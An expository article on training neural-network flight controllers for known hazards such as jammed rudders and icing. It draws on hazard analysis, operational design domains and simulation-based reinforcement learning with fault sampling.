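# Training learned flight controllers for conditions known in advance to be unsafe

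## Flight controllers that learn, and the conditions that endanger them

A learned flight controller is a program, usually a neural network, that commands an aircraft's rudder, elevator and other controls, and is trained to do so instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Researchers train these controllers in simulators or on recordings of pilots' flying. Engineers can name many of the dangers long before the first flight, such as jammed control surfaces, stalls, ice and false sensor readings, and can include them in the training. They then have to decide whether the trained controller is good enough to fly with.

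In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained a controller on a simulation of a healthy Cessna Citation 500, a small business jet, then tested it with a fault it had not trained on. Ten seconds into a simulated flight, the rudder jammed at 15 degrees. The aircraft's rotation rates swung widely at first, then the controller began moving the elevator and ailerons around new resting positions that offset the stuck rudder. It also kept commanding the rudder in the opposite direction, with no effect. The aircraft stayed stable and completed its climb, but its bank angle was about 15 degrees from the commanded one, its pitch angle was about 5 degrees off, and it had a large sideslip (the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going).

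Dally and van Kampen also trained a version of the controller on the aircraft with the rudder already jammed. They removed its control of the rudder and stopped rewarding it for holding the sideslip at zero. This version tracked pitch and roll about as well as the original did on a healthy aircraft, though the sideslip remained large. They treated this as a side experiment because engineers seldom have a simulation model of a broken aircraft. Where engineers do have one, or can build one that is close enough, this becomes the more interesting experiment because it shows how much it helps to train for a failure that anyone could list in advance.

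Loss of control in flight accounted for 61 percent of the deaths in commercial flight accidents between 2009 and 2018, according to figures cited by Dally and van Kampen. In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, Balachandran and Atkins explain that loss of control usually begins with bad weather or a failure on board, after which the crew responds wrongly and the aircraft departs from normal flight.

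### The control loop

A flight controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's motion, and the controller compares it with the desired motion and computes commands. Actuators then move the control surfaces, the air pushes on them and changes the aircraft's motion, and the sensors measure again. On a conventional aeroplane, the elevator on the tail pitches the nose up or down, the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and the rudder on the fin swings the nose left or right. These motions affect one another, so a deflected rudder also rolls the aircraft, and the ailerons can help compensate for a stuck rudder.

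Dally and van Kampen's controller runs this loop 100 times a second and consists of two networks. The outer network uses the error in altitude to set a target pitch angle. The inner network takes nine numbers: the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, the current control inputs for the three surfaces, and the three rates of rotation. It outputs how far to shift the elevator, ailerons and rudder from their present settings. A separate conventional autothrottle holds the airspeed. No input indicates that the rudder has jammed, so the network can respond only to the errors and rotations that the jam causes. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) instead give the controller of a small uncrewed aircraft a description of the fault, including which surface has stuck and at what angle. They assume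 that sensors on the actuators can supply this information.

Hand-designed controllers use gains, which are factors that turn an error into a command, such as two degrees of elevator for each degree of pitch error. The right gain changes with the flight condition, because a control surface produces much more force in fast air than in slow air. Engineers therefore tune a simple controller at each of several known flight conditions and switch among them as the aircraft speeds up or climbs, a method called gain scheduling. Dally and van Kampen object that such a schedule relies on known aircraft dynamics and so cannot cope when a failure suddenly changes them. Engineers could add failures to the schedule, but it would then need too many entries, a problem Marquis and Farhood point out for switched controllers in general. If each of three surfaces either works or is stuck at one of five positions,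 there are already 216 combinations, before accounting for speed, altitude or weather.

A learned controller replaces the schedule with one function, *a* = π(*s*), called the policy, where *s* is what the controller observes and *a* is what it commands. Training sets the policy's weights, which number about 14,000 in Marquis and Farhood's plainest network, including those in an auxiliary part used only during training. The policy is harder to read than a schedule, in which an engineer can look up the gain for a given speed. No single weight corresponds to the jammed rudder, so an engineer can find out what the policy does in that case only by testing or analysing it.

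Some learned controllers keep changing their weights in flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known attempt, the Intelligent Flight Control System, which NASA and Boeing developed from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B fighter. In test flights between 2006 and 2008, a neural network adapted to structural damage and control-surface faults. It improved pitch control under damage. Under control-surface faults, results ranged from a slight gain in pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations driven by the pilot's own corrections, and later refinements brought clear improvements. Dally and van Kampen instead froze their policy's weights after training. A frozen policy cannot adapt beyond what its weights already allow, but it flies with the same weights that engineers tested.

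### Two ways of training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy flies a simulated aircraft, a formula scores each step with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of future rewards,

E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For their inner network Dally and van Kampen used a penalty based on the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, each weighted and capped. With γ at 0.99 and 100 steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Training this network took a million steps, which comes to less than three hours of simulated flight. Nothing in its reward refers to stalls, structural loads or damage. A danger shapes a policy of this kind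 only if it appears in the reward or in the simulated flights.

The simulator also has to match the aircraft in mundane details, such as how often the policy receives observations. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained its policy on 40 to 50 observations a second, although earlier flight tests had supplied only 10 to 20. The first real flights went poorly for a different reason, because the aircraft struggled to keep a moving target in its field of view. In later flights with virtual targets, the policy flew much as it had in simulation, without violent rotations or erratic commands.

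Imitation learning uses recordings that pair what a pilot or an existing controller observed, *sᵢ*, with the command that followed, *uᵢ*. The algorithm picks the weights that make π(*sᵢ*) as close as possible to *uᵢ* over the whole set. This is a form of supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), specialists from Airbus, Thales, Safran and other firms, limited their analysis to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, which they considered a reasonable first step towards certification. Their analysis therefore excludes reinforcement learning, the method behind the jammed-rudder result.

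Training a controller for a known danger by reinforcement learning requires a simulator that models the danger accurately. Training it by imitation requires recordings of a pilot or another controller flying through the danger well, which may be scarce for a rare emergency.

### Normal and abnormal conditions

Engineers describe an aircraft's limits by its flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude, load and attitude for which they designed it. One edge of the envelope follows from a short formula. In level flight the lift must equal the weight *W*, and lift is ½ρ*V*²*SC*, where ρ is the density of the air, *V* the airspeed, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient. The coefficient grows with the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, up to a maximum *C*max. Beyond that angle the wing stalls and loses lift. The lowest speed for level flight is therefore

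*V*stall = √( 2*W* / (ρ*SC*max) ).

Dally and van Kampen cut the maximum lift coefficient by 30 percent in their icing test, which by this formula raises the stall speed by about a fifth. Ice narrows the range of speeds at which the aircraft can fly, whatever controller is on board.

A nominal condition is one with no fault, upset or extreme disturbance. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a stall, a spin or an extreme bank. Delseny and colleagues define a fault as the actual or supposed cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure. A system has failed when it no longer performs its function. Strictly, the broken bearing is the fault and the immovable rudder is the failure, but writers on flight control use either word for the jam itself. Faults and upsets can occur separately. The jammed rudder in the Citation simulation was a fault without an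 upset, since the aircraft stayed stable, and a pilot can stall an aircraft that has no fault by pulling the nose up too far.

All of these can belong to the foreseeable operating conditions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, adopts a definition of the term that covers conditions inside and outside the system, "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions". Conditions can therefore be foreseeable even if they are rare or dangerous. The operational design domain is the part of those conditions that a particular component is designed to handle. Two controllers for the same aircraft can face the same foreseeable conditions but have different domains, for example if only one is designed to handle a jammed rudder.

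### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, provides a convenient way to sort such conditions. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, as when glare obscures a camera's view. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. The flight examples in this table are illustrations.

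| Area | Flight example | What engineers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Known, safe | Level cruise in light turbulence | Keep it safe as the design changes |
| Known, unsafe | The rudder jams, and no test has shown that the controller copes | Change the design or restrict its use, then test |
| Unknown, unsafe | A wiring change delays rudder commands whenever the de-icing system draws power, and nobody has noticed | Search by analysis, simulation and flight test |
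| Unknown, safe | A lost panel adds drag that no engineer considered, and the controller corrects for it | Nothing specific |

Applying the grid to a jammed rudder takes it outside the standard's scope in two ways. The draft text of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), covers only road vehicles, and it excludes faults that fall under ISO 26262, the companion standard on electrical and electronic failures. The two questions behind the grid make just as much sense for a broken part, so the grid can still be used to sort such conditions, but the standard has no authority over aircraft and using the grid does not gain an aircraft approval.

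In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a report for the US road-safety agency, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) explain that an unknown-unsafe scenario becomes known-unsafe once somebody identifies it, and known-safe once engineers have built in a countermeasure and demonstrated that it works. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm, moves scenarios from unknown-unsafe to known-unsafe, and training can then move them to known-safe. The specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone could ever identify every unknown-unsafe scenario.

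*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that the size of an area in the grid represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how likely each scenario is and how severe the harm would be. Training a controller on fifty mild faults may therefore reduce risk less than training it on a single severe fault that occurs more often.

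Writers disagree about where the known-unsafe area lies. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, give inputs from outside the operational design domain as their example of it, and inputs from outside the training data as their example of the unknown-unsafe area. Becker and colleagues describe a car well inside its domain, on a highway in good weather, that meets glare its camera cannot handle. Their example is the better guide for aircraft. Including a jammed rudder in a controller's domain means only that the controller is intended to handle one, and the scenario stays known-unsafe until tests show that it can. The training set does not determine which scenarios are unsafe either, since the first Citation controller stayed stable through a jam that was absent from its training.

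### Three meanings of "unsafe"

The word "unsafe" is ambiguous in these discussions. It can mean that the aircraft is outside its design limits, flying too fast for its structure or too slowly for its wing. It can mean that a condition is hazardous whatever is flying the aircraft. It can also mean that nobody has yet shown that this particular controller handles the condition, which is the sense that matters for moving a scenario across the grid.

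Training directly affects the last of these. If engineers train a policy on the jammed rudder and the policy then passes suitable tests, the condition is no longer unproven for that policy, though it may remain unproven for another policy on the same aircraft.

Training sometimes lessens a hazard that every controller faces. In Dally and van Kampen's simulation, retraining with the jammed rudder removed most of the error in pitch and roll. It did not remove the sideslip, which they considered inevitable at that rudder angle. However, the retrained controller had no reward for reducing sideslip, so the experiment does not show how small a controller could have made it. Training on a known danger can also produce a worse policy if the danger makes the task harder to learn. The controller trained on the healthy aircraft completed its climb under ice but lost 13 percent of its airspeed, while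 the version trained on the iced aircraft deflected the elevator more aggressively and ended with a larger altitude error.

In some situations, a controller has no safe response to learn. Balachandran and Atkins plotted an aircraft's speed during take-off against its position on the runway. One curve bounds the speeds at which the aircraft can still brake to a stop before the runway ends, and another bounds those at which it can continue safely after losing an engine. In the region between the curves, neither stopping nor continuing is safe if an engine fails. Even though this danger is known in advance, the only remedy is to stay out of the region. Marquis and Farhood met a similar limit when choosing faults for training. They let surfaces stick at no more than half of full deflection, because countering an aileron stuck at its limit could leave the opposite aileron too little authority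 to deal with wind.

Training a flight controller cannot change the aircraft's design limits, such as the strength of a wing spar or the stall speed of an iced wing. Training is still valuable because a policy can learn to stay further from those limits, or to get back inside them after an upset.

A jammed rudder can therefore become known-safe for a controller, in the standard's sense, even though the aircraft is still damaged and harder to land than before. It is accurate to call the condition "handled", but not "nominal".

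### Avoiding, training and handing over

Engineers can respond to a known danger by keeping the aircraft out of it, training the controller for it, or handing control to something else when the danger arises. Becker and colleagues sort their 126 example measures for an automated highway system into three similar groups: restrictions on use, design improvements, and fallback arrangements together with guards against misuse. Training is one kind of design improvement.

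Avoiding unsafe conditions requires less of the controller than any other approach. An operator can forbid flight into known icing, and Balachandran and Atkins calculated the minimum thrust that keeps a take-off clear of the region where no choice is safe. Avoidance works when a condition can be recognized in time, but a rudder can jam in flight without warning. Restricting the operational design domain does not help an aircraft that a failure has just pushed outside it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the same point about road vehicles, arguing that a safety standard should also require an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces a vehicle out of its domain at short notice.

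A controller that hands over control needs a competent person or system to receive it. Mohseni and colleagues propose monitors that detect a network's errors and alert the driver to take over. Balachandran and Atkins's watchdog system can also take control from the pilot or autopilot, give it to a controller that accounts for the aircraft's limits, and return it when the danger has passed. It penalizes needless switching, which confuses crews. Run-time assurance is the general name for monitoring a controller in flight and altering or replacing its commands when they would break a safety limit. However, a fallback also works only under certain conditions. The take-off version of this watchdog assumes that every actuator works, so it would not cover a jammed rudder. A car whose fallback fails can often still stop at the roadside, but an aircraft has to be flown until it is on the ground, which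 is much of the reason to train on known faults.

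## Listing unsafe conditions before training

Engineers who want to train a controller on known dangers first need a list of them. Accident records and pilots' experience supply many entries, but a new kind of controller can also fail in ways nobody has seen. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, drew up such a list for a neural network that nobody had built, intended for "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test studied at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the test, a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman, an aircraft that accompanies a lead aircraft in formation. The wingman would start well away from the lead, which a human pilot would fly, then move to a chosen position behind it and stay there. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet, with a safety pilot on board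 who could take control at any time.

### From losses to requirements

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method from Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It concentrates on commands instead of the broken parts that older methods focus on, because a system can cause harm even when every part works. In Have Leash, for example, one component might send a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots. A command of 500 feet per second (296 knots) would then make the wingman accelerate towards 500 knots.

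The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for the system will not accept. The analysis for Have Leash lists five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the test's goals. Hobbs and colleagues then name six hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss in unfavorable surroundings.

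| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain | Injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft |
| The aircraft loses control | Injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft |
| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | Injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too aggressively for its pilot or structure | Injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft |
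| The aircraft loses its recorded data before anyone can copy them | Failure to achieve the test's goals |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Failure to achieve the test's goals |

Lost data counts as unsafe because the crew would have to fly the test again, at further risk to themselves. Including the failure to carry out planned operations also rules out useless policies that avoid the other hazards, such as one that prevents collisions by keeping the wingman far away from the lead.

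The engineers then draw a control diagram, with boxes for controllers and the things they control, and arrows for commands and feedback. In Have Leash, the network sends commands for pitch, roll, yaw and speed to a safety filter, which corrects any that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its airspace. A selector passes either the filtered commands or the safety pilot's commands to the aircraft. The network, the filter and the pilot then receive both aircraft's positions as feedback. By working through the diagram, Hobbs and colleagues found that the system needed several more signals, including one that alerts the pilot to faults in the network.

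For each arrow, the engineers ask how the command could be unsafe. The method recognises four ways:

1. The controller gives a command in a situation where it does harm, such as a turn that takes the wingman too close to the lead.
2. The controller gives no command when the aircraft needs one, for instance because the network has a fault.
3. The command comes too early or too late, which can happen if the network falls out of step with the rest of the aircraft.
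4. A continuous command lasts too long or stops too soon, as when the wingman goes on turning after it has reached its position.

The overlong turn is only an illustration, because Hobbs and colleagues' table for the network's commands has no entry about duration. After listing the unsafe commands, the engineers write causal scenarios that explain how each could occur. They then write requirements to prevent each scenario or limit its effects.

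### From jet wash to a training penalty

Before the analysis, Hobbs and colleagues had collected 14 "common cause scenarios" from interviews with people involved in the project. These were conditions that could lead to one or more of the hazards. Icing can lead to a loss of control, and so can flying through jet wash, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. If an aircraft loses its GPS signal, it may come too close to another, leave its airspace or fail to carry out the plan. A pilot who is distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high acceleration could contribute to every hazard except the loss of data. An attacker who gained control of an aircraft could cause all six hazards.

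The analysis of jet wash, for example, leads to a requirement on how the network is trained. A wingman that crosses the wash quickly may be unharmed, but one that lingers there can suffer wear or lose control. In this case, a command from the network is unsafe if it would cause a loss of control. In Hobbs and colleagues' causal scenario, the network gives such a command because engineers trained it without considering safety constraints. They therefore require training with penalties for breaking these constraints, with the safety filter switched on, or both.

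The penalties need something measurable, and Hobbs and colleagues supply it in a set of "soft" constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced. One asks the wingman to close in at less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet from the lead. For jet wash, they ask it to stay at least 50 feet from the path that the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds. A simulator can check this at every step by computing

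*d*(*t*) = min ‖ *x*wingman(*t*) − *x*lead(*t* − τ) ‖, for τ between 0 and 60 seconds,

where *x* is an aircraft's position. Whenever *d* falls below 50 feet, the simulator can subtract something from the reward. Hobbs and colleagues call their rule an oversimplification. Real wash sinks and drifts with the wind, so a policy trained on this penalty learns to avoid the places where the lead has been, and some of the wash will be elsewhere.

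Jet wash also creates requirements unrelated to training. The safety filter has no information about the wash, so the safety pilot has to watch for paths that lead into it. If the lead reports a wrong position, the wingman's network may avoid the wrong area and fly into the wash. More training on jet wash would not prevent this, so one or both aircraft must check that the lead's reports are plausible.

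The requirements for lost signals are less complete. If the wingman does not receive the lead's position, it must alert the lead's pilot and the operator, then follow a contingency plan such as holding its course, loitering or returning to base. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing these plans is a substantial task in itself. They also require the network to tolerate "a reasonable amount of noise or dropouts" in its measurements. Developers must decide how long a reasonable dropout can last, for example half a second or half a minute, before they can train the network to handle it. The tables also give no probabilities, so they are little help in deciding how often each condition should appear in training.

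### Conditions that Have Leash avoids

Much of the safety of Have Leash comes from avoiding hazardous conditions. The aircraft would fly only by day and in weather clear enough for visual flight. Altitude limits would keep them away from terrain, and the lead would fly preplanned manoeuvres. The plan allows no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft at a safe distance. If other traffic did come close, the safety pilot would fly the wingman until that traffic had left.

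With these exclusions, the network does not need training for situations such as the lead aircraft disappearing into cloud. The weather rule should also prevent most icing, since ice forms mainly in cloud and freezing rain, but icing still belongs on the list because crews sometimes misjudge the weather. Exclusions suit a flight test because the crew can wait for better conditions. An operational wingman would have less choice, and Hobbs and colleagues say their analysis covers only a subset of what an operational system would require.

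They treat the edges of the flight envelope similarly. On the test aircraft, a monitor hands control to the safety pilot when quantities such as angle of attack or airspeed pass set limits. In training, the simulated flight would end at the same limits. A policy can learn to stay within them if ending early reduces its reward. However, it gets no experience beyond the limits, so it cannot learn how to return, and the safety pilot remains responsible for recovery.

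Under the plan, the human pilots take over and end the test if conditions depart from the foreseeable ones. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the lead's pilot, the wingman's pilot or the ground crew will notice when this happens. The assumption is reasonable for the conditions they chose to exclude, because several people are watching a short, planned flight in daylight and can easily see darkness, cloud or a strange aircraft. The pilots can also compare their instruments with the view outside.

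The assumption is doubtful, though, because the team's own list includes pilots who are distracted or disoriented. One requirement is that the safety pilot end the test on becoming distracted, but that is when the pilot is least likely to realise that anything is wrong. The lead's pilot cannot always see the wingman. The ground crew can see the data the wingman sends down, but a wrong reading may look normal on a screen. All of them could miss a departure that leaves every displayed number within its usual range.

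### From a list to a domain

A simulator needs quantities and ranges, so an entry such as "icing", or the plan's provision for "reasonable" manoeuvres by the lead, is too vague to be much use. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how aviation engineers can supply the quantities and ranges. The engineers start with all the foreseeable operating conditions for the whole aircraft, then allocate some or all of them to each system and component as its operational design domain.

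Kaakai and colleagues describe a domain with three groups of parameters. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind and ice. Operational parameters include altitude, Mach number (airspeed divided by the speed of sound) and angle of attack. System-health parameters cover the failures and the amount of wear that the component should handle. For Have Leash, icing would become a range of temperatures and moisture levels, and a lost GPS signal would become a system-health parameter, perhaps the longest gap that the network must tolerate. The engineers may also record how often each value occurs, which would supply some of the frequency information missing from the hazard tables.

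Separate ranges for each parameter are rarely enough to describe a real domain, which is usually only part of the region the ranges enclose. For example, if altitude runs from 0 to 40,000 feet and Mach number from 0 to 0.9, the ranges include an aircraft standing still at 40,000 feet.

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a machine-learning component for take-off. The component contains a trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The component's domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. The component must still handle the lower take-offs, for instance by passing them to a function that does not use the model.

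The example allowed Kaakai and colleagues to sort the data that a component may meet in service.

| Category | Definition | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits, and correct under the requirements | Mach 0.1 at sea level, for the component |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level, for the model |
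| Feasible corner case | Inside the domain, with several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level, for the component |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that the component is not meant to meet | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level, for the model |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of an error in handling the data | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 feet |
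| Novelty | Inside the domain as described, but outside it if the description had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, at an air temperature that the engineers did not consider |

The same flight condition can fall into different categories for the model and the component, so calling a condition an edge case means little without naming the part of the system. The word "nominal" also has an unfamiliar meaning in these categories. Suppose engineers design a controller for a rudder stuck anywhere between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right, and the rudder sticks at 5 degrees. This position is well inside the controller's domain, so the measurements can be nominal data even though the aircraft is not in a nominal condition.

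### A missing requirement

The upper limit in the take-off example is Mach 0.4. Kaakai and colleagues point out that heavier aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, can often exceed this speed during take-off, and they give Mach 0.5 as the limit that would then apply. Mach 0.4 is correct if the engineers intended the component only for lighter aircraft. If they also intended it for cargo aircraft, they have missed a requirement and may not find out until one of those aircraft takes off.

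Such a mistake can go unnoticed throughout development. The engineers collect take-off data up to Mach 0.4, train the model on some of them and test it on the rest, and the model may pass every test. Then a cargo aircraft makes a routine take-off at Mach 0.45, and the model receives an input unlike anything in its training. In terms of the ISO grid, the condition was unknown to the engineers because of a gap in their requirements, although anyone who worked with heavy aircraft could have told them about it.

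The component can detect this mistake because airspeed is already one of its parameters. A simple check can detect that Mach 0.45 is above the limit and switch to another function. Kaakai and colleagues recommend that engineers study such outliers and extend the domain where necessary. The engineers would then need data from the added range, and would have to train and test the model there too.

A missing parameter is harder to detect than a wrong limit. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. If engineers describe the domain only by altitude and Mach number, the model cannot account for temperature. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225 when the aircraft is flying at Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet. The example exaggerates the effect, because at the same airspeed the absolute temperature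 would have to differ by a factor of almost 1.8 to produce that gap. Temperature can still cause a smaller error of this kind, and neither Mach number would look unusual.

Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in service may not detect novelty data at all, because if the engineers had known which measurement would reveal the problem, they would have made it a parameter of the domain. Sometimes a monitor can catch the consequences, for example when the model gives a command outside its permitted range. Otherwise the best protection is a thorough search for parameters before training. The possibility of a missing parameter is also the main weakness in Have Leash's assumption about noticing departures. People looking at altitude and Mach number would have no more reason for alarm than a program checking the same two values.

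### Operating conditions from recorded data

Experts can usually give a sensible range for each parameter, but they find it much harder to describe how the parameters depend on one another. A suitable landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose drawing the domain from recorded operations instead. Their method, which they developed at the German Aerospace Center, treats each recorded condition as a point and gives it an influence that fades with distance. For a condition *x*, the influence of recorded point *i* is

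α*ᵢ*(*x*) = exp( −½ *dᵢ*(*x*)² ),

where *dᵢ* is the distance between the two, measured in units of a width that the method sets for that point. Points with close neighbours get wide influences, which fill the small gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. The method then combines the influences into a single score,

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) (1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)).

A condition one width from one recorded point and two widths from another has influences of 0.61 and 0.14, which combine to a score of 0.66. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold using recorded conditions they set aside, so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar conditions, such as 10 percent. Engineers can also supply examples they know are outside the domain. The method then shrinks the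 influence of nearby recorded points until the score at each of those examples falls below a set limit.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on systems that warn pilots of collisions with other aircraft. They already knew the domains of these systems, so they could check the answers. They used 622,110 recorded states for a system that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for one that gives horizontal advice. At every threshold, more than 99 percent of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. Among all test conditions, 79 percent belonged to the domain for the vertical system and 74 percent for the horizontal one.

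The method also rejected many valid conditions. At thresholds between the lowest and the one chosen to exclude 10 percent, it recognised 59 to 63 percent of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46 to 66 percent for the horizontal one. No states were recorded in large parts of either domain, and the method accepts few conditions far from a recorded point. For a safety limit, rejecting valid conditions is better than accepting invalid ones. But a monitor based on such a domain would still be a nuisance in service, because it would often reject conditions that the controller could handle.

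A convex hull encloses a set of points like a skin stretched tightly around them, so it also encloses any hole in the middle. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical system's data and checked how many conditions from that region each method would wrongly accept. The convex hull accepted 55 percent of them. Their own method accepted 4 percent, and about half a percent when given examples from the region to exclude. Such a hole might be a combination of altitude and speed that no aircraft can safely fly, even though each value is ordinary by itself. An expert who specifies the range for each variable separately will include the hole without noticing.

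An engineer could also find a forgotten requirement in recorded data. Records from a fleet that included cargo aircraft would contain take-offs above Mach 0.4, and an engineer comparing them with the specified limit would see the conflict before training began. The records would not show the effect of air temperature unless they included temperature, because the method can use only the parameters it is given.

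The method has a more basic limitation for known-unsafe conditions. Christensen and colleagues stress that their domain reflects where operational data are dense, not where operation is safe. If crews often fly into mild icing without incident, the domain will include it. The domain will exclude a jammed rudder if no recorded flight had one, even if engineers intend to prepare the controller for it. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the method to support expert judgement, especially where expertise is scarce.

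The two approaches are most useful where their results differ. A condition found in the records but not in the experts' list may reveal a missing requirement or a bad habit that the operator should stop. Training may still need to include conditions that only the experts list, though examples of a jammed rudder or an iced wing will usually have to come from a simulator.

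## Training on faults and disturbances in simulation

A simulator can reproduce a jammed rudder any number of times, but an engineer first has to decide how a jam changes the aircraft's motion, at what angles the rudder can stick, and how often it happens. Marquis and Farhood describe their choices in enough detail to trace how a stuck rudder is represented in the simulator's equations and how it leads to a change in the policy's weights.

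### From a stuck rudder to new weights

The simulator computes the forces on the aircraft from the deflection of each control surface. To jam the rudder, it ignores the policy's rudder command and uses a fixed deflection instead,

δstuck = λ δmax,

where δmax is the rudder's largest deflection and λ is a number between −1 and 1. A second number, either 0 or 1, records whether the rudder has jammed. Each aileron has its own pair, so six numbers describe any combination of these faults. The numbers can change at every step of the simulation, which lets Marquis and Farhood start a fault at a random moment. If every jam began at the tenth second, the policy might learn a response that works only from the state the aircraft is usually in at that moment.

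The aileron faults required a change to the aircraft model. On the real aircraft a single signal drives both ailerons, so healthy flights provide no data on what happens when they move unequally. Marquis and Farhood added a term for the pitching motion that unequal aileron movement causes, and gave it a coefficient of −0.02. They had identified the rest of the model in earlier experiments, so the model has the least evidence behind it in one of the conditions they wanted to train for.

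The simulator also varies ordinary disturbances. It adds a steady wind of 3 to 5 metres a second from any direction, gusts, sensor noise, a delay of up to one step, and random errors in the aerodynamic coefficients. This technique, called domain randomisation, makes the policy less likely to rely on details of the simulator that may not match the real aircraft.

The reward at each step has three parts:

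*r* = Σ *aᵢ* exp(−*bᵢ* |*eᵢ*|) + 0.02 Σ log *mⱼ* − 0.2 ‖*u* − *u*previous‖².

The first part rewards small errors *eᵢ* in position, attitude, direction of travel and rates of rotation. Position counts most. Along each axis, an aircraft exactly on its path earns 0.5, one a metre off earns 0.35, and one five metres off earns 0.08. In the second part, *mⱼ* is the margin left on each control, which falls from 1 at its normal setting to 0 at its limit. The third part penalises sudden changes in the commands *u*. The formula does not penalise sideslip. Marquis and Farhood reward the direction of travel instead of the heading so that the aircraft can point into a crosswind. The same choice lets an aircraft with a jammed rudder fly somewhat sideways along the right path. Dally and van Kampen had to remove a sideslip term from their reward to allow this.

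After a batch of simulated flights, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the weights. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and the advantage *A* of an action is the amount by which the outcome beat that estimate. The algorithm changes the weights to increase the average of

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* ),

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. Suppose an aileron deflection kept the aircraft with the jammed rudder closer to its path than the critic expected. The advantage is positive, so the update makes that deflection more likely in similar situations. With ε at 0.2, a common value, the formula gives no credit for making it more than 20 percent more likely. This prevents a few unusual flights from changing the policy too much at once. The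 simulator then flies a new batch with the new weights.

### How often the fault should occur

Let *c* stand for a condition, such as a rudder that sticks at 10 degrees after 12 seconds in a light wind. Training maximises

*J*(π) = E[ *R*(π, *c*) ], with *c* drawn from *q*(*c*),

where *R*(π, *c*) is the expected sum of discounted rewards when policy π flies in condition *c*. The engineer chooses the training distribution *q*(*c*), which need not match *p*(*c*), the frequency of each condition in real flying.

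If the rudder jams once in 100,000 flights and the simulator samples jams at that rate, a training run of 10,000 flights will contain 0.1 jams on average, and about nine in ten such runs will contain none. If the engineer instead makes the rudder jam in 20 percent of simulated flights, a run of the same length will contain about 2,000 jams.

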